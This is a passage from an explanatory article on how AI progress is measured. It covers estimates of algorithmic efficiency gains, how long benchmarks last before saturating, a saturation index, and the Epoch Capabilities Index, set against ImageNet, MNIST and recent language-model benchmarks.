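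Ho and colleagues found that the computation language models needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is narrower than the one for ImageNet, and the central estimate is almost the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on how fast AI could speed up its own development, still cites both rates. Ho and colleagues also found that additional computation had contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods had.

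### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later studies questioned whether such equations measure improvement in methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that developers with better methods may also choose different amounts of computation. The data don't record the quality of a developer's methods, so the equation can attribute the effect of methods to computation, or the reverse. Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, called this a potentially devastating criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and wrote that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. The same objection applies to the ImageNet equation, which also treats all networks from the same year as having equally good methods.

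Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. To look for methods that could account for it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together these innovations made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

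Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The researchers compared the LSTM, the type of network behind ULMFiT, with the transformer, the design behind BERT and later language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended this trend to the amounts of computation used in 2023 and attributed a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training text, and 2.6 to all other innovations. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold per year.

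This total depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, but the estimate is for budgets about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the total considerably.

If the finding holds, a rate of algorithmic progress has no meaning without a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who keep the same modern transformer design but train it with more computation each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% per year when compared with an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of a slightly older transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the standard equation is wrong for this reason, and that better algorithms might deliver little if computation stopped growing.

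There is some evidence of the same effect in image classification. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 experiment in which Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network. Modern training techniques cut its error by more than half without more data or computation. But a miniature vision transformer, a type of network that does very well on ImageNet when given a lot of computation, did badly when limited to 1989 levels. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain is for matching AlexNet's score, which takes little computation by later standards, so it could understate how much new designs helped the largest networks.

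Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) returned to the fixed-score method. It used a public competition in which entrants train a small language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible, with the training text held constant and the model size roughly constant. Gundlach compared the competition's records with the original GPT-2 of 2019 and estimated a gain of about 1.6-fold per year, or a doubling every 17 to 18 months, which is close to Hernandez and Brown's result for ImageNet. When he added rough estimates for better training text and better use of it, the rate rose to about 2.2-fold per year.

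Studies of recent large models give higher figures. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the field made computation 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. The computation used to train the top-scoring model in this sample grew about 5,000-fold. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation. Better methods mattered much more for small models, and among major developers the computation needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

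MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a 16- to 60-fold efficiency gain per year for models from 2023 to 2025, based on a line through the models that reached each level with the least computation. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found direct estimates ranging from 2- to 400-fold per year. As with AlexNet, two points close in time can produce almost any rate. In an extreme case described by Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the computation. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

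The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | Systems | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for required computation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, AlexNet's score | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet, fitted trend | 2.2-fold | 11 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, fitted equation | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
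| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach | Small language model, fixed text | 1.6-fold | 17 to 18 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2023–2024 | about 3.5-fold | about 7 months |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

The higher recent figures include sources of progress that the ImageNet studies mostly left out, so they don't prove that research has sped up. Developers now filter their training text, generate some of it with other models, and train small models to imitate larger ones. The computation for the larger model usually doesn't count towards the small one's total, so imitation looks like a gain in efficiency. Ho suspects that most of the recent gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. His best guess, including all stages of training, is a 10-fold gain per year,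 with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

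## How long benchmarks lasted, then and now

Studies of algorithmic progress hold a score fixed and measure the resources needed to reach it. A more popular argument is that AI systems used to need decades to match people on a new benchmark and now need only a few years. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Dynabench*, with a chart comparing the best scores on MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE and other benchmarks with human performance. *Dynatask* (2022) puts the time to saturation at several years for MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard, a speech recognition test, and at about a year for GLUE, SuperGLUE and the reading test SQuAD.

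Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, an update of the chart by Kiela and three co-workers, adds that SuperGLUE lasted even less time than GLUE. The dates only partly support this. Models took about 14 months to pass GLUE's human baseline and 20 months to pass SuperGLUE's, but they closed 95% of the gap to SuperGLUE's baseline in the first five. Which benchmark lasted longer therefore depends on whether one counts the time until models passed the human baseline or until they came close to it.

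### What the chart's scale hides

The chart has to fit accuracies, error rates and GLUE's mixed average onto one axis. Contextual AI gives the formula:

height = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every line starts at −1 and crosses human level at 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data with −100 as the starting point. The table below applies the formula to scores from earlier sections, using the winning score from the first contest as ImageNet's starting score.

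| Benchmark | Starting score | Human score | Later score | Height of later score | Height of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% (1998) | 99.8% | 99.77% (2012) | −0.06 | +0.40 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 71.8% (2010) | 94.9% | 97.75% (2017) | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| GLUE | 70.0 (2018) | 87.1 | 88.5 (2019) | +0.08 | +0.75 |

One unit of height is 23 percentage points on ImageNet but only half a point on MNIST, or 50 of the 10,000 test digits. MNIST lasts so long on this scale largely because its starting score was high. If the line started from the 1998 linear classifier, which had a 12% error rate, the best system from that year would already be at −0.04, and MNIST would look almost solved from the start.

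The chart puts the human score at zero, but the height of a perfect score differs between benchmarks. The ImageNet winner of 2017 and the best GLUE system of July 2019 are almost level on the chart, although the ImageNet winner had covered more than half of the distance from the human score to a perfect one and the GLUE system only about a tenth.

How long ImageNet lasted also depends on which human score is used. Counting from the first contest in 2010, models took five years to beat Karpathy's score, three to beat the second annotator's, and seven to beat the two combined.

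### Trackers that stopped

A curve on a public chart may also end because people stopped collecting scores. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, one of the first broad trackers, was active only during 2017. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built it and merged eight earlier collections into it, including srconstantin's. It covered games, images, speech and text. They also marked which problems the most capable people can solve, though they called human performance "a very arbitrary standard".

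Other trackers depended on Papers With Code. Our World in Data used the site's data for its ImageNet chart, which it last updated in July 2024, a year before the site closed. Our World in Data's chart of scores relative to human performance stops in 2023. By then, Kiela and his co-workers considered their 2021 chart "hopelessly outdated" and had added harder tests of language models. The curves for these tests were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE, partly because developers now tested models with few or no training examples from the task.

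Leaving out benchmarks with flat scores can make overall progress look faster than it was. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a Stanford HAI interview about the AI Index, the report's team describes analysing some 50 benchmarks and publishing just over 20. The team left some out because scores had barely moved. The best ImageNet accuracy, for instance, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022, a gain of about 50 validation images, which is less than one standard error.

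### Steady growth, standstills and bursts

Famous benchmarks are a small and unusual sample. Ott and colleagues collected results from Papers With Code for 3,765 image and language benchmarks, and only about half had scores from three or more dates. Most of the rest were never saturated because hardly anyone used them.

The researchers found 654 benchmarks with at least one measure that had five or more record scores spread over at least a year. Some benchmarks had several such measures, so there were 1,079 curves in all. A program then grouped the curves by shape.

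| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little or no improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Long standstill, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

ImageNet is cited as an example of steady growth. A long flat stretch was weak evidence that progress on a benchmark had ended, since about two in five of the curves that had one later rose sharply. A forecaster looking at CIFAR-10 in 2016 would have faced the same uncertainty.

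The grouping can't show why a curve went flat. The program rescaled each curve to run from its lowest score to its highest before comparing shapes, so a record stuck at 60% looks the same as one stuck at 99%. Scores may have hit a ceiling, methods may have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest. The one-year minimum also excludes benchmarks that models saturated within months, which matter most to the claim that benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter. Ott and colleagues still conclude that early flattening had become more common in the years before 2021.

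### An index of saturation

Saturation is the state in which the best systems score near the ceiling and can no longer be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a number in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Their index uses the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of test examples *n*:

1. It replaces *n* with its square root, *m* = √*n*, so a test with 10,000 examples counts as if it had 100.
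2. It calculates the standard error of the gap between the two scores: SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ).
3. It divides the gap by this standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. The index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The reduced test size is about 22, the standard error is 3.4 points, and *R* is 0.30, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

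Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 language benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that AI developers use in their own reports. They call an index of 0.7 or more high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. For the index to reach 0.7, the gap between first and fifth place must be no more than 0.6 of these enlarged standard errors.

These counts depend heavily on the first step. When the researchers used the full test size instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for estimating what share of them is worn out.

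A benchmark's age made surprisingly little difference to its index. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. If all benchmarks wore out at the same pace, and 43% did so within two years, far more than 55% should be worn out after five. Newer benchmarks may therefore be wearing out faster. But developers also tend to abandon benchmarks that no longer separate their models, so the old ones still in use may be those that wear out most slowly. Data from a single date can't distinguish between these two explanations.

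Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help, but the sample included only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks with larger test sets had lower indices, partly because a larger *n* shrinks the standard error used in the formula. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age, though the comparison rests on few cases.

The index can also be high when top scores are far from perfect. The top models on LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, were within 1.1 points of one another at about 79%, and the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, since a new method could still spread the scores out. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index by type of task. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks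 had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. He suggests that the instructions for writing tasks omit information the ideal answer depends on, such as a reader's taste. Star ratings of reviews have a similar problem.

### ImageNet's index from 2012 to 2016

The index works for any accuracy on a fixed test set, so it can also describe the old ImageNet contest. ImageNet (2012) lists the top five teams' error rates as 16.42%, 26.17%, 26.98%, 27.06% and 29.58%, counting only the AlexNet entry that used no outside data. For 2016, ImageNet lists the top five error rates as 2.99%, 3.03%, 3.04%, 3.17% and 3.26%. The fifth-best scores for the years in between come from germank's unofficial list.

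| Year | Best error | Fifth-best error | Saturation index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.42% | 29.58% | 0.00 | 71 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.75% | 0.55 | 14 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 9.51% | 0.18 | 23 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 5.03% | 0.44 | 16 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 3.26% | 0.96 | 3.4 |

The index jumped in 2013, when most teams copied AlexNet's approach and their scores bunched together, then fell in 2014, when GoogLeNet and VGG scored clearly better than the rest. By 2016 it was higher than the index for MATH-500.

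Even then, the top five teams were not all equally accurate. The fifth team made 265 more mistakes than the winner on the 100,000 test images, a gap of 3.4 ordinary standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues calculate their index as if the test had only 316 images, on which the same difference in error rate would amount to less than one mistake. They shrink the test size on purpose, because benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of examples would otherwise almost never count as saturated.

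ImageNet results also continued to improve after 2016. The winning error fell by another 25% in 2017, and the top-1 record kept rising until 2022. The index of 0.96 in 2016 showed that the leading teams had similar scores, but it wasn't a sign that progress was about to end.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and it has been one of the main tests of recent models. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) charts the scores. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5% at launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

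Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain.

Error rates are a poor way to compare these tests with older ones, because a rise in accuracy from 5% to 50% cuts the error rate by less than half. Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, measure gains the same way at both ends of the scale. On Tier 4, the odds rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to about 41 right answers for every wrong one.

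| Benchmark | Period | Change in accuracy | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 to 2012 | 99.3% to 99.77% | 9 years |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 2010 to 2017 | 71.8% to 97.75% | 21 months |
| CIFAR-10 | late 2010 to December 2019 | 79.6% to 99.37% | 20 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 to November 2026 | 8% to 74.2% | 4 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 1.5 months |

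By this measure, scores rose about five times as fast on Humanity's Last Exam as on ImageNet, and about 14 times as fast on Tier 4. Low starting scores make the new benchmarks harder to finish, so low starting scores can't explain the shorter lifetimes. The common claim holds for these examples, at least.

It is harder to say how much faster AI itself is improving. If all the questions on a test are about equally difficult, a small gain in skill can let a model go from failing most of them to solving most of them, while scores rise slowly on a test with a wide range of difficulty. Makers of recent tests also often remove questions that current models can answer, as Phan and colleagues did. Those models missed some of the remaining questions by chance, so a slightly different model will get some of them right without being better overall.

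These two benchmarks are also famous partly because their scores rose so quickly, and MNIST and ImageNet partly because they stayed useful for so long. Scores on some other benchmarks have risen more slowly. Akhtar and colleagues found that ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles first published in 2019, still separated the top models. ANLI, the set of trick questions on which GPT-4o scored 71.4%, has also stayed difficult for years. Kiela and colleagues report that its makers collected the questions in three rounds and used those from earlier rounds to train the models that people had to fool in later ones. Models of the time that scored above 90% on ordinary questions of this kind correctly answered no more than half of those from the last two rounds.

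Developers also spend far more on computation than they did in the 2010s, and their budgets have kept growing steeply. A benchmark's short lifetime shows how fast scores rise with that spending, the rate that matters for predicting what AI can do next year, but not how fast they would rise on a constant budget.

The biggest change is probably the move from specialised to general models. The networks that set MNIST records could only read digits, and each new benchmark needed its own system and training set. Today a developer can run a new general model on dozens of tests on the day of its release. If it beats the record on ten of them, a single advance has shortened the useful life of ten benchmarks. Counting short-lived benchmarks as separate evidence therefore exaggerates how much is known about the pace of progress.

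### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark separates models only while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that models now pass through this middle range so quickly that no single test can show a long trend. Its solution, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, is to fit all models and benchmarks to one scale:

expected score = σ( *a* × (*C* − *D*) )

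*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for ImageNet. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores together.

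This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and to continue the scale with a harder benchmark when an easy one saturates. Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2 units higher. It scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above the newer model's capability. A third model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 50%, which puts it 4 units above the old model.

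In November 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on its index, five points above the previous record. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the jump equals about four months of progress at that rate.

The points have no natural meaning, because the zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to give them meaning by placing people's scores on the same scale. The data linking benchmarks can also be sparse. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a variant that measures four abilities instead of one, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores.

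A single capability number works only if models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. This is roughly true of general language models but not of the specialised systems of the 2010s. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 made three times as many mistakes on ImageNet as EVA-02, a network built for images. If ImageNet were the only benchmark linking the two, the index would rate EVA-02 as more capable, although it can't answer any questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Extending the index back to AlexNet would have the same problem.
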